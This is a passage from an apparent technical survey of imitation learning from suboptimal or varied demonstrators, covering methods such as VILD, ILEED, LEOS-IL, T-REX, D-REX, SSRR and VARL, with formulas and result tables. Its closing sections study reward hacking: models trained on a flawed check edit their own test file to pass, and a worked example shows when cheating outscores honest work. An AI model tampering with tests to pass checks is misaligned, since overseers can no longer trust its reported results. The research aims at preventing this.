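The code only partly solves this problem. At the forks, code 1 could mean "left, then left" and code 2 "right, then right", which are the routes the demonstrators took. But code 1 could also mean "left, then right" and code 2 "right, then left". Every turn would still reveal the code, and left and right would still be equally common at each fork, so the objective has the same value for this wrong pair of routes as for the correct pair. Real driving is less ambiguous, because the car's position usually shows which side it has just taken.

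A code also doesn't indicate quality. Even if InfoGAIL separated the careful writer from the hasty one, a policy with randomly drawn codes would be right only 72.5% of the time, so someone would have to work out which code belongs to the careful writer. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested InfoGAIL with demonstrators of unequal skill and found that it could do well with particular codes but did quite poorly on average.

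### Splitting the reward into task and style

InfoGAIL has one discriminator for all styles, so it doesn't separate the purpose of the task from the way each person does it. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split the reward itself. Demonstrations with strategy i get the reward

Rᵢ(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + αᵢSᵢ(s, a),

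where R₀ is the task reward that all strategies share, Sᵢ is a reward for the particular strategy, and αᵢ is a weight chosen in advance. Each strategy has its own policy πᵢ and its own discriminator, built as in AIRL:

Dᵢ(s, a) = exp(Rᵢ(s, a)) / [exp(Rᵢ(s, a)) + πᵢ(a | s)].

Training adjusts R₀ and all the Sᵢ together to maximise

Σᵢ { E_demo,i[log Dᵢ] + E_policy,i[log(1 − Dᵢ)] − αᵢE[|Sᵢ|] }.

The last term penalises large strategy rewards. It therefore favours putting anything that helps explain all the strategies in R₀, which is not penalised, over repeating it in every Sᵢ. PARED also used a separate discriminator for each of its two audiences, but those had no shared part.

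The simulated demonstrators were policies trained to do a task in deliberately different ways. On a pendulum-balancing task with 20 strategies, the learned R₀ correlated 0.998 with the true task reward, compared with 0.51 for a single AIRL reward trained on all the data. For a one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled, the correlations were 0.943 for R₀ and 0.89 for AIRL. The strategy rewards were less precise. On the pendulum task, their average correlation with the preferences used to create the strategies was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for AIRL trained on each strategy alone.

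Chen and colleagues had ten students guide a robot arm by hand to return table-tennis balls with a push, a slice or topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. R₀ averaged 1.48 on the human recordings and 1.28 on copies altered to make the return fail. The labels identified the type of stroke, not the student. The researchers also kept only successful returns that closely resembled the assigned stroke, which removed most of the differences in skill before training began.

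The method assumes that every demonstrator is close to optimal at the task. If most of them share a bad habit, the method can treat that habit as part of the task. For the three operators who behave as if a pause were worth 3, 4 and 5 points, the penalty is smallest when the shared reward for pausing is 4. If two operators value the pause at 4 and the third at 0, the penalty is again smallest at a shared value of 4, and the operator who doesn't waste time appears to have a personal dislike of pausing.

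### Skill as random error

Other methods assume that all demonstrators would act the same way if they could, and that the less skilled are simply less reliable. In VILD, demonstrator k intends a good action a but carries out

u = a + noise, with noise drawn from a bell curve of variance Cₖ.

VILD estimates the variance for each demonstrator along with a reward for the intended actions:

1. For each recorded action u, estimate the intended action a. The estimate favours a high value of r(s, a) − (u − a)²/(2Cₖ), so it stays close to what a precise demonstrator did but can move further from what an imprecise one did.
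2. Update each Cₖ from the gaps between recorded and intended actions.
3. Update the reward so that the intended actions earn more than the policy's own.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward.

Step 3 serves much the same purpose as a discriminator, but it compares the policy with a corrected version of the demonstrations. The size of the correction depends on Cₖ. Moving the estimate 0.5 away from the recorded action lowers the reward by 12.5 if the variance is 0.01, and by 0.125 if it is 1.

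Tangkaratt and colleagues made ten synthetic demonstrators by adding different amounts of noise to one well-trained policy. They also tried drawing the data for step 3 mostly from the demonstrators with the lowest estimated variance. The table shows the total rewards:

| Task | GAIL | InfoGAIL | VILD, even sampling | VILD, favouring precise demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 551 | 1,244 | 1,848 | 4,559 |
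| Ant | 209 | 675 | 1,426 | 3,719 |
| Walker2d | 1,410 | 1,668 | 2,132 | 3,470 |
| Humanoid | 284 | 4,047 | 4,840 | 3,781 |

On the first three tasks, most of the improvement over GAIL came from the sampling. VILD ranked the demonstrators accurately by noise level, although its estimates for the noisiest ones were less exact. A second kind of noise varied with time and the size of the movement, as human motor noise does. With this noise, the version with even sampling got worse on all four tasks, while the other version still reached 4,394 on HalfCheetah.

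VILD models each operator's errors as random, so it cannot represent a consistent error. If most operators stop the gripper at the can and one always stops 5 mm to its left, VILD treats that operator as having random errors of about 5 mm and gives their demonstrations less weight. This is reasonable if the offset is a mistake but wasteful if it is an equally good way to grip the can. If all the operators stop 5 mm to the left, VILD treats that as the intended position.

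VILD also gives each person a single level of skill, though someone may be good at grasping and bad at placing. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, let skill vary with the situation. Their method, ILEED, describes each state by a list of numbers f(s), roughly the skills that the state calls for, and each demonstrator by a list ωᵢ of how good they are at each skill. The expertise of demonstrator i in state s is

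eᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ),

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and applies the logistic function σ. Where there are N possible actions, the demonstrator's behaviour is

πᵢ(a | s) = eᵢ(s) · π(a | s) + (1 − eᵢ(s))/N.

With four actions and an expertise of 0.8, a demonstrator follows the good policy π 80% of the time and picks at random otherwise. If π always takes one particular action, that action appears 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, ILEED instead widens the spread of the good policy's actions as expertise falls. Training chooses π, f and ω together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. ILEED has no discriminator. If every expertise is 1, it is the same as ordinary cloning.

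The same recordings can fit more than one solution. An action that appears 85% of the time could come from a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.8 following a policy that always takes it, or from a perfect demonstrator following a policy that takes it 85% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the good policy has a unique solution if f is known and the states share skills in certain ways. Shared skills help because changing a demonstrator's expertise in one state also changes it in others.

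ILEED has better evidence from human data than VILD. Its tests included the robomimic recordings and human chess endgames as well as simulated demonstrators in grid worlds. It beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7%.

But human mistakes are rarely spread evenly over all actions. Suppose a state offers four actions. Operator A takes the right one 90% of the time and a particular wrong one 10% of the time, while operator B takes each of those two actions half the time. If each supplies half the data, the best fit for this state gives both operators an expertise of 1 and a "good" policy that makes the mistake 30% of the time. Lowering B's expertise would fit the data worse, because it would spread some probability over the two actions that B never takes. ILEED then learns the same policy as cloning would.

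### Skill as a mistaken goal

A consistent mistake can look like the pursuit of a slightly wrong goal. IRLEED, the method of Beliaev and Pedarsani, uses their model of a shared true reward r plus a personal deviation εᵢ. With a precision of βᵢ, demonstrator i acts according to

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a)),

where Qᵢ is the long-term value of an action under the reward r + εᵢ. This is noisy rationality with a bias for each person.

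Suppose r and εᵢ are weighted sums of measurable features, such as time spent pausing. Training updates each demonstrator's deviation by βᵢ times the difference between how often a feature appears in their recordings and how often the current model of that person predicts it. The update to the shared reward is the sum of these updates, so precise demonstrators have more influence on it. If only one demonstrator pauses, both the shared reward for pausing and that demonstrator's deviation rise at first. The models of the other demonstrators then predict pauses that their recordings don't contain, which lowers the shared reward again.

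The recordings alone don't determine this split, so the practical version penalises large deviations, as Chen and colleagues do. It builds on IQ, a method that learns reward and policy in a single network without a discriminator.

Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED in a simulated grid world with 121 combinations of bias and noise, where it earned on average 30.3% more reward than standard inverse reinforcement learning. On a simulated moon-landing task with three demonstrators who were both biased and noisy, IRLEED, learning from recordings alone, reached 1.34 times the best demonstrator's score, while IQ reached 0.81 times and ILEED 0.84 times. With clean demonstrations, all three methods scored within 2% of the best demonstrator.

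The experiment with human data combined recordings of skilled people playing two Atari video games with recordings of a trained policy. The table gives the average scores:

| Game | Training data | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Policy only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders | Policy and people | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Q*bert | Policy only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Q*bert | Policy and people | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

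Only IRLEED gained much from the human recordings. These came from screenshots of a web browser, and their colours and frame rate differed from those of the policy's recordings. With only two sources, a single deviation has to cover human style, human mistakes and the colours of the screen. The gain shows that keeping the sources apart was useful, but it doesn't show that IRLEED identified anyone's mistakes.

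### From who acted to how well

LEOS-IL, a method by Pan and colleagues, turns the recognition of demonstrators into a score for quality. It assumes that there is one good policy and one poor policy, and that each demonstrator's data are a mixture of the two:

ρᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ · ρ_good(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) · ρ_poor(s, a).

The expertise level αᵢ is the share of demonstrator i's state-action pairs that come from the good policy. The poor policy can be any behaviour, not just random action as in ILEED, so the model allows for mistakes that people make consistently.

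Under this assumption, the only reason a pair can point to one demonstrator over another is that it is good or poor. Let f(s, a) be the probability that a pair is good, where good and poor pairs are equally likely beforehand. If all demonstrators supply the same amount of data, the probability that demonstrator i produced the pair is

P(i | s, a) = [αᵢf + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − f)] / Σⱼ[αⱼf + (1 − αⱼ)(1 − f)].

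Suppose operator A has an expertise of 0.9 and operator B of 0.2. A pair that is certainly good (f = 1) comes from A with a probability of 0.9/1.1, or 82%. A pair that is certainly poor comes from A with a probability of 0.1/0.9, or 11%. A classifier that learns to predict who acted can therefore reveal f, provided that someone knows the expertise levels. Since nobody does, LEOS-IL estimates both in turn:

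1. Give each demonstrator a random expertise level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a network to output f for each pair. Convert f into a prediction of who acted with the formula above, and compare the prediction with the demonstrator's actual identity.
3. Set each αᵢ to the share of that demonstrator's pairs for which f is above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If the expertise levels end up almost identical, with a variance below 0.0005, start again with new random levels.
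5. Show an expert a few of the pairs and their labels. If most of the labels are wrong, replace every f with 1 − f and every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ.

Step 5 is necessary because that replacement leaves the formula unchanged, so the identities alone can't determine which group is good. The main experiments used five such queries, though one was enough.

The second stage trains a policy on the reward −log(1 − f) and keeps adjusting f, because the policy will reach states that no demonstrator visited. The loss for f now has three parts. The first is the identity loss from step 2. The second is −log(1 − f) averaged over the policy's pairs, which trains f to score everything the policy does as poor. The third blends the policy's pairs with demonstrations that currently look good and trains f to output the proportion of the blend that came from the demonstrations. After each round, LEOS-IL reselects these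 demonstrations, always taking a fixed share k of the data with the highest scores.

Treating the policy's output as poor makes f partly an ordinary discriminator, with the usual problem that the policy may become good and still be treated as poor. Pan and colleagues therefore stop picking new demonstrations once the selection has settled. Without this rule, the reward on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130. With human demonstrators, the same part of the loss could also make f rely again on incidental cues such as the colour of the gripper.

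Even a perfect f doesn't guarantee that the policy imitates the good demonstrator. The reward is high wherever f is high, so a policy could earn more by repeatedly returning to the few highest-scoring pairs than by doing the whole task. The paper proves that the policy recovers the good behaviour under a condition that rules this out, but that condition might not hold in practice.

### Results for wide and narrow ranges of skill

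The experiments used six synthetic demonstrators, each with 5,000 state-action pairs from a mixture of the same two policies, one fully trained and one from early in training. In one test, the expertise levels ran from 0.1 to 0.9, so half the data were good. In the other, they ran from 0.05 to 0.15, so only a tenth were. The table compares LEOS-IL with GAIL trained on all the data and GAIL trained on the good pairs alone, which requires labels that LEOS-IL doesn't have:

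| Task | Expertise | GAIL, all data | GAIL, good data only | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,387 | 5,660 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 3,036 | 9,278 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 77 | 294 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 949 | 3,703 | 3,959 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,440 | 5,542 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,163 | 9,194 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 37 | 244 | 195 |
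| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 738 | 3,533 | 2,962 |

LEOS-IL also finished well ahead of RIL-Co, Weighted GAIL and ILEED on every task, but the comparison with ILEED depends partly on when training stops. On Swimmer with the wide range, ILEED averaged 17 at the end of training, but its best saved version scored 345, more than LEOS-IL. Identifying that version requires knowing the true reward.

With the wide range of expertise, the first stage labelled at least 99.9% of the pairs correctly on all four tasks and estimated the expertise levels almost exactly. The narrow range was harder because the identity classifier has little to learn from when demonstrators are similar. On Ant, LEOS-IL ranked the six demonstrators correctly but estimated their levels at 0.15 to 0.25 instead of 0.05 to 0.15, and only 52% of the pairs it labelled good were good. The second stage raised this to 98%. Without the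 repeated selection, the final reward would have dropped to 3,316.

That selection relied on information a developer wouldn't normally have, because Pan and colleagues set k to the true share of good pairs, which was 0.5 in one test and 0.1 in the other. Setting k too low did little harm, but setting it too high did a lot. In the narrow test on Ant, the reward was 5,888 with k at 0.05 and 1,757 with k at 0.2.

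### When a personal mistake looks like skill

All six demonstrators drew on the same good policy and the same poor one, so none had their own style or made their own kind of mistake. The chess and text studies suggest that real people differ in both. A small calculation shows how such differences could affect LEOS-IL, assuming unlimited data and a network that can represent any f.

Suppose operators A and B supply equal amounts of data. A acts well 90% of the time and otherwise drops the can, while B acts well 20% of the time and otherwise misses it. Their good actions look the same. Even if LEOS-IL starts from the correct expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.2, it goes wrong in step 2. Only A, the more skilled operator, drops the can, and the formula gives A the highest probability when f is 1, so the best fit for dropping the can is f = 1.

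Step 3 then raises A's expertise to 1, because all of A's pairs now count as good, and leaves B's at 0.2. In the next round, f settles at 0.97 for the good actions that both operators share and stays at 1 for drops. The reward −log(1 − f) is 3.6 for a good action and has no upper limit for a dropped can. Querying the expert wouldn't help, because 95% of the labels are correct and the method changes them only if most are wrong.

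Harmless differences in style can have a similar effect. In an extreme case, every state-action pair reveals who acted, perhaps because each of six operators moves at a distinctive speed. The best f is then 1 for everything done by operators whose current expertise estimates are above the average, and 0 for everything else. In the first round those estimates are random numbers, so who counts as an expert is random. Step 3 turns the estimates into ones and zeros, and later rounds leave them unchanged.

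The safeguard in step 4 doesn't catch this, because it checks for expertise levels that are too similar, and these are as different as they can be. The problem isn't visible in the loss either. With the six expertise levels from the wide test, an f that perfectly separated good pairs from poor ones would have an identity loss of 1.62, while dividing the operators into two groups of three gives 1.10, so training favours the division by person. At best, if the three most skilled operators happened to be in the "good" group, 74% of the labels would be correct.

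Real recordings probably lie between this case and the experiments. A single step of a robot's movement reveals less about its operator than 100 chess games do about a player, and some steps look the same whoever is operating the robot. But speed alone could often be enough to identify the inexperienced operators in robomimic.

A developer could check for this problem by asking the expert about several pairs from each operator, instead of a few from the whole collection. If LEOS-IL labels everything A did as good but the expert rejects one in ten of A's actions, the score is tracking the operator rather than the quality of the work. Removing speed and other personal features from the network's input would also help, though it can't remove a mistake that only one operator makes.

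## Adding rankings, preferences or correctness checks

LEOS-IL uses an expert's answers about a few actions only to identify which of its two groups of actions is good. Other methods build judgements of quality into the reward itself. A policy trained this way can outperform every demonstrator, because its reward doesn't level off once the policy matches them.

### Why a ranking can take a policy past its demonstrators

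A policy trained only to match the demonstrations ends up only as good as they are. In the example of the careful and the hasty writer, it gets 72.5% of answers right and makes typos in 20%. Suppose an editor reads a large batch from each writer and ranks the careful writer's batch higher. A reward of −1 for a wrong answer and −1 for a typo would explain this ranking. The policy that maximises this reward is always right and never makes a typo, so it outperforms both writers.

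More than one reward is consistent with ranking the careful writer above the hasty one. For example, a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a typo gives the careful writer an average of −0.03 per answer and the hasty one −0.12. A policy trained on that reward would put a typo in every answer. A second comparison, in which a right answer without a typo is preferred to a right answer with one, would rule out this reward.

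Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, study this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If comparisons were random, each would halve the range of weights that still fit, so seven would exclude more than 99% of it. Real comparisons overlap, so they exclude less. The paper also proves that the learned policy beats the demonstrators if

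J(best policy) − J(demonstrators) > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ).

J is the total discounted true reward, ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learned policy and the best one in how often they encounter a feature. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. With an error of 0.01, demonstrators must then fall more than 2 points short of the best policy, and with an error of 0.1, more than 20. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat than good ones because they fall further short of the best policy.

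A more detailed reward doesn't have this effect by itself. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) extracts a reward for every token from a language model fine-tuned on mostly model-written demonstrations. The reward is the log-probability that the finished model gives the token, minus the log-probability from a version saved halfway through fine-tuning. Further training on this reward improved the model's answers on four sets of instructions. But the reward comes from the demonstrations alone, so a misspelling that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning would get a positive reward.

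### T-REX: a reward fitted to ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX. It starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a network r(s) to give higher-ranked trajectories a larger total reward. The loss is

L(r) = −Σ log [ exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)) ],

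where the sum runs over pairs in which trajectory τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, and R(τ) is the sum of r(s) over the states in τ. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to totals. If the better trajectory's total is 2 higher, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss, and if it is 2 lower, the pair adds 2.13. The policy then trains on r by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short clips cut from them. Each clip gets the rank of its trajectory, although a clip from a good trajectory can be worse than one from a poor trajectory. For video games, T-REX also blanks out the score and the number of lives on the screen, because the network could otherwise learn to read the score.

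In the main tests, the demonstrations came from a reinforcement-learning agent at early stages of its training, and the true reward supplied the ranking. The table shows how far three simulated robots travelled when the methods learned from the poorest and from the best of several sets of demonstrations:

| Task and demonstrations | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, poorest set | 12.52 | 7.39 | 46.90 |
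| HalfCheetah, best set | 89.87 | 26.28 | 143.40 |
| Hopper, poorest set | 3.70 | 8.09 | 15.13 |
| Hopper, best set | 7.95 | 12.63 | 15.80 |
| Ant, poorest set | 1.56 | 0.95 | 4.93 |
| Ant, best set | 54.64 | 5.84 | 7.34 |

GAIL beat the best demonstration on Hopper, which it could not have done by matching the demonstrations exactly. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so GAIL's usual positive reward may have acted as a bonus for staying upright. T-REX did badly with the better Ant demonstrations, and its learned reward tracked the true reward less closely on Ant than on the other two robots.

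T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, while GAIL never did. The researchers had given GAIL ten demonstrations from the best version of the agent because they found GAIL "very sensitive to poor demonstrations". But the comparison is weak evidence about demonstration quality, because earlier work had found that adversarial methods fail on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations.

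Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices, ranked by their true scores. T-REX scored 6,869 on Q\*bert, where the best novice recording scored 875, and it beat the novices at Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It failed at Ms Pacman and scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge. In a separate test, paid online workers watched pairs of the agent's games and picked the better one. Their majority choices agreed with the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, but it scored almost nothing at Enduro, where agreement was lowest.

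T-REX never refits its reward to the policy's output, so nothing prevents the policy from exaggerating a feature that merely accompanied a high rank. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Every Pong demonstration was a loss, and the better ones probably lasted longer.

### D-REX: rankings made by adding noise

D-REX, the method in Brown, Goo and Niekum's paper, needs no one to rank anything. It creates its own ranked trajectories:

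1. Clone a policy from the unranked demonstrations.
2. Choose a noise level ε between 0 and 1. At each step, replace the policy's action with a random one with probability ε.
3. Record several trajectories at each of several noise levels.
4. Rank trajectories with less noise above those with more.
5. Fit a reward to this ranking with the T-REX loss, and train a new policy on it.

The method assumes that the demonstrators do better than random actions and that more noise makes behaviour worse. Brown and colleagues checked the second assumption with policies cloned from partly trained agents. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, average performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

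D-REX outscored the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks and outscored GAIL in seven. On HalfCheetah, the only demonstration scored 188, GAIL 85 and D-REX 973. GAIL did better on Hopper, with 2,700 to D-REX's 2,072, and on Pong, where D-REX also scored below the demonstrators. These figures are for the best of three training runs, and choosing that run requires knowing the true score.

Ranking demonstrations by how much noise was added can keep some incidental cues out of the learned reward. Random actions don't change the starting position of a blue block that the robot never touches, so that position is equally common at every noise level, and rewarding it wouldn't help reproduce the ranking. Noise also makes fumbled grasps more common, so the learned reward should penalise them.

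Habits differ from slips because adding noise makes them less frequent. For example, the operator who holds still before reaching for a door handle might do nothing in 10 of every 11 recorded actions in that state. If the robot has eleven possible actions, a cloned policy does nothing 91% of the time without noise, 50% at ε = 0.5 and 9% at ε = 1. Pausing is then more common in the higher-ranked behavior, so D-REX can reward suboptimal habits even while it corrects slips. The tests above couldn't show this for human habits because they used only synthetic demonstrators.

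### Correcting an adversarially learned reward

The D-REX loss uses the order of the noise levels but not the distances between them. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) considers three trajectories and shows that, if the total rewards of the least and most noisy ones are fixed, the loss is lowest when the middle total is exactly halfway between them. If those two have 0% and 100% noise, the middle trajectory therefore gets the same total whether it has 1% noise or 50%.

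The researchers added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks and found that performance usually followed an S-shaped curve,

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level and the other four numbers depend on the task and policy. This curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship that D-REX assumes.

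Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), uses the curve to correct a reward learned by a discriminator:

1. Train AIRL on the poor demonstrations, which gives a first reward and a first policy.
2. Add different amounts of noise to the policy, record trajectories, and add up the first reward over each.
3. Fit the S-shaped curve to these totals.
4. Train a second reward so that each trajectory's total is close to the curve's value at its noise level.
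5. Train a new policy on the second reward.

AIRL's discriminator learns to evaluate the current policy, so its reward may be unreliable for much noisier behaviour. The researchers therefore also added noise to the policy during AIRL training. On Ant, this raised the correlation between the final reward and the true reward from 0.615 to 0.970.

With synthetic demonstrators, the trained policies scored as follows:

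| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, the researchers made five attempts and picked the learned reward that correlated best with the true reward. A developer without the true reward couldn't choose this way.

Chen and colleagues also guided a robot arm by hand through five weak topspin strokes in table tennis. The SSRR policy succeeded in 75% of its strokes and AIRL in 20%, and SSRR's successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations. This is a rare direct comparison between a plain adversarial reward and a corrected one on human data, though it covers only one type of stroke and a handful of trials. SSRR still relies on noise to identify bad behaviour, so it is also likely to reward habits that noise disrupts.

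### Preferences that choose what to imitate

A reward fitted to a few human preferences can be badly wrong about behaviour that nobody compared. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, therefore don't train the policy on it directly. Their method, PAIL, uses the preference reward to decide which trajectories the policy should imitate, and a discriminator supplies the policy's reward:

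1. Ask which of two short clips from the demonstrations is better, repeat this for a limited number of pairs, and fit a preference reward with the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Weight each demonstration τ in proportion to exp(R(τ)/β), where R(τ) is its total preference reward.
3. Train the discriminator to separate the weighted demonstrations from the policy's output, and train the policy on the discriminator reward.
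4. From time to time, pick some of the policy's own recent trajectories, favouring those with a high preference reward, and add them to the demonstrations.
5. Ask for preferences on clips where several versions of the preference reward disagree most, refit it, and continue from step 2.

The constant β sets how strongly the preferences affect the weight PAIL gives each demonstration. If one demonstration's total is 2 higher than another's, it gets 7 times the weight at β = 1 and 55 times at β = 0.5. A low β reduces the weight of poor demonstrations, but it also exaggerates chance differences among good ones.

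PAIL reweights the demonstrations, as confidence labels do, but step 4 also lets its policy surpass the demonstrations. The policy still learns to match a collection, but that collection improves as the policy does. On eight simulated movement tasks with few preferences, Cao and colleagues report an average improvement of 73.2% over competing methods.

Step 4 could also weaken cues that separate people from machines. When every human image shows a different gripper from the policy's, an ideal discriminator scores all the policy's images 0. If the policy's own selected trajectories make up half the weighted collection, an image that is equally common in the selected trajectories and in the policy's current output scores 0.33, and one that is twice as common in the selected trajectories scores 0.5. The policy could then learn from the difference between these scores, even though the grippers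 still differ.

Other methods combine the two kinds of feedback differently. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* trains on demonstrations and preferences in a single adversarial framework. L2D, which Pan and colleagues describe, uses a small number of quality labels to find good demonstrations among those from people with different styles. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) obtains preferences from a person who takes over when the policy is about to go wrong. It predicts the states the policy was heading towards and treats the person's action as better than the policy's in those states. The method assumes that the person always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, so it learns a habit in the corrections as a preference.

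### VARL: multiplying the check by the discriminator

Some tasks have an automatic check of correctness, such as a set of unit tests. RAL uses a discriminator in place of such a check, whereas VARL, the method that Damani and colleagues published in July 2026, uses both. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

R(x, y) = V(x, y) · D(φ(y), x),

where V is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. The feature map φ reduces the answer to the properties that the discriminator should compare. It can be as simple as deleting the model's reasoning, or it can replace a whole story with a short description of it.

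A wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks, so if all eight answers in a group fail, the policy doesn't learn to fail in a more human way. Adding V and D instead would still reward the most human-looking failure. Because D affects the reward only for passing answers, VARL also leaves the policy's failed answers out of the discriminator's training. The discriminator then can't use obvious errors to identify the policy's answers.

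Multiplying the reward by a correctness check limits which reward formulas work. If the reward were log D instead of D, a passing answer at D = 0.5 would earn −0.69 and a failing one 0, so the policy would do better by failing. The formula −log(1 − D) is always positive but has no upper limit, so a few unusual answers could dominate an update. Using D itself avoids both problems because it always lies between 0 and 1.

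Multiplying D by the correctness check puts correctness first for each answer but not necessarily for the policy as a whole, because the average reward is the pass rate times the average D of the passing answers. Suppose rewriting a program passes the tests 90% of the time with D at 0.3, while making a small edit passes 60% of the time with D at 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.27 for rewriting and 0.30 for editing, so the policy would choose editing even though it passes less often. Adding would give 1.2 for rewriting and 1.1 for editing, so the policy would choose rewriting.

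Adding the discriminator's score, D, to the verifier's score fails when the verifier has a loophole. Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a model can solve 20% of problems honestly, with D at 0.5 for every honest attempt. It can also cheat, which always passes the verifier, but the discriminator recognises cheating and gives it a D of 0.02. Adding the scores gives an average of 0.70 for honest attempts and 1.02 for cheating, so cheating scores higher until the model can solve more than 52% of problems. Multiplying them gives 0.10 and 0.02, so honest attempts score higher from the start. But if the discriminator hasn't yet learned to recognise cheating and also gives it 0.5, multiplying favours cheating too, by 0.50 to 0.10.

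### Bug fixes, stories and a flawed check

In the bug-fixing experiment, which used human demonstrations, VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%. A model trained on the tests alone reached about the same accuracy but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL's edits were close in size to those of human programmers. Since the discriminator reward alone had produced small edits without improving accuracy, the gain must have come from the tests.

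Stories have no objective check, so Damani and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compare each generated story with a human one and passed the story if the model preferred it. The same model served as the feature map, describing every story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in a few sentences each. The discriminator compared these descriptions, not the stories. A different model, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation.

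VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's verdicts alone raised it slightly more but made the stories much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. They still lost to human stories in most comparisons, and both win rates depend on language models' judgments.

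The researchers then repeated the experiment with a discriminator that read the full stories. It relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories fluctuated widely in length during training. Gemini also accepted the policy's stories less often than when the discriminator read the descriptions. PARED also used length as a feature, but its refitted discriminator kept the length steady. Refitting therefore doesn't guarantee stability when a discriminator can use any cue in a full text.

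In the number puzzle Countdown-Code, a model can pass by editing its own test file. About 10% of the model-written demonstrations contained cheating, but VARL held the cheating rate to about 1%. It also raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the accuracy of a model trained with a tamper-proof check.

Models trained on the flawed check alone still cheated in nearly every answer, even when the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model had the highest weight the researchers tried. The penalty compares probabilities token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The discriminator reads the whole output and can learn to distinguish the two by the edited test file.

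As the loophole example would suggest, the added reward worked substantially worse than the multiplied one on Countdown-Code. The two worked about equally well on bug fixing, where passing the tests and making small edits are compatible. Damani and colleagues don't claim that VARL will always prevent cheating. It depends on demonstrators who mostly behave well. If most of them had cheated, the discriminator would probably not have learned to score cheating low.

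### Human habits that pass the check

The check removes the reward for mistakes it detects, and the discriminator still determines the reward for other mistakes. Suppose VARL trains the policy from the two-writer example with a perfect check of whether answers are right, and the discriminator reads the full text. Right answers with a typo make up 10.45% of all human answers, while only 1% of the policy's right answers contain a typo. A right answer with a typo therefore gets a reward of 0.91, a right answer without one gets 0.39, and a wrong answer gets 0. If the policy can learn to be right every time, it ends up with typos in 14.4% of its answers, the same rate as in the humans' right answers.

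If the feature map corrects all spelling first, every right answer earns 0.42 and the policy has no reason to add typos. The choice of features therefore determines which harmless-looking faults the policy copies. VARL's three experiments made different choices:

| Task | What the check covers | What the discriminator receives | Faults that could still earn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Results of the unit tests | The finished program | Unclear variable names, typos in comments |
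| Stories | A language model's preference | A description of the story | Plot holes and clichés that the judge tolerates |
| Countdown-Code | A test that the model can edit | Both finished files | Cheating, if it is common enough in the demonstrations |

The last column is derived from the reward formula because Damani and colleagues didn't measure these faults in the first two tasks. Small edits can be a fault too. If a programmer patches a badly designed function instead of replacing it, the code may still pass every test, and a discriminator trained on such patches would reward the policy for making them.

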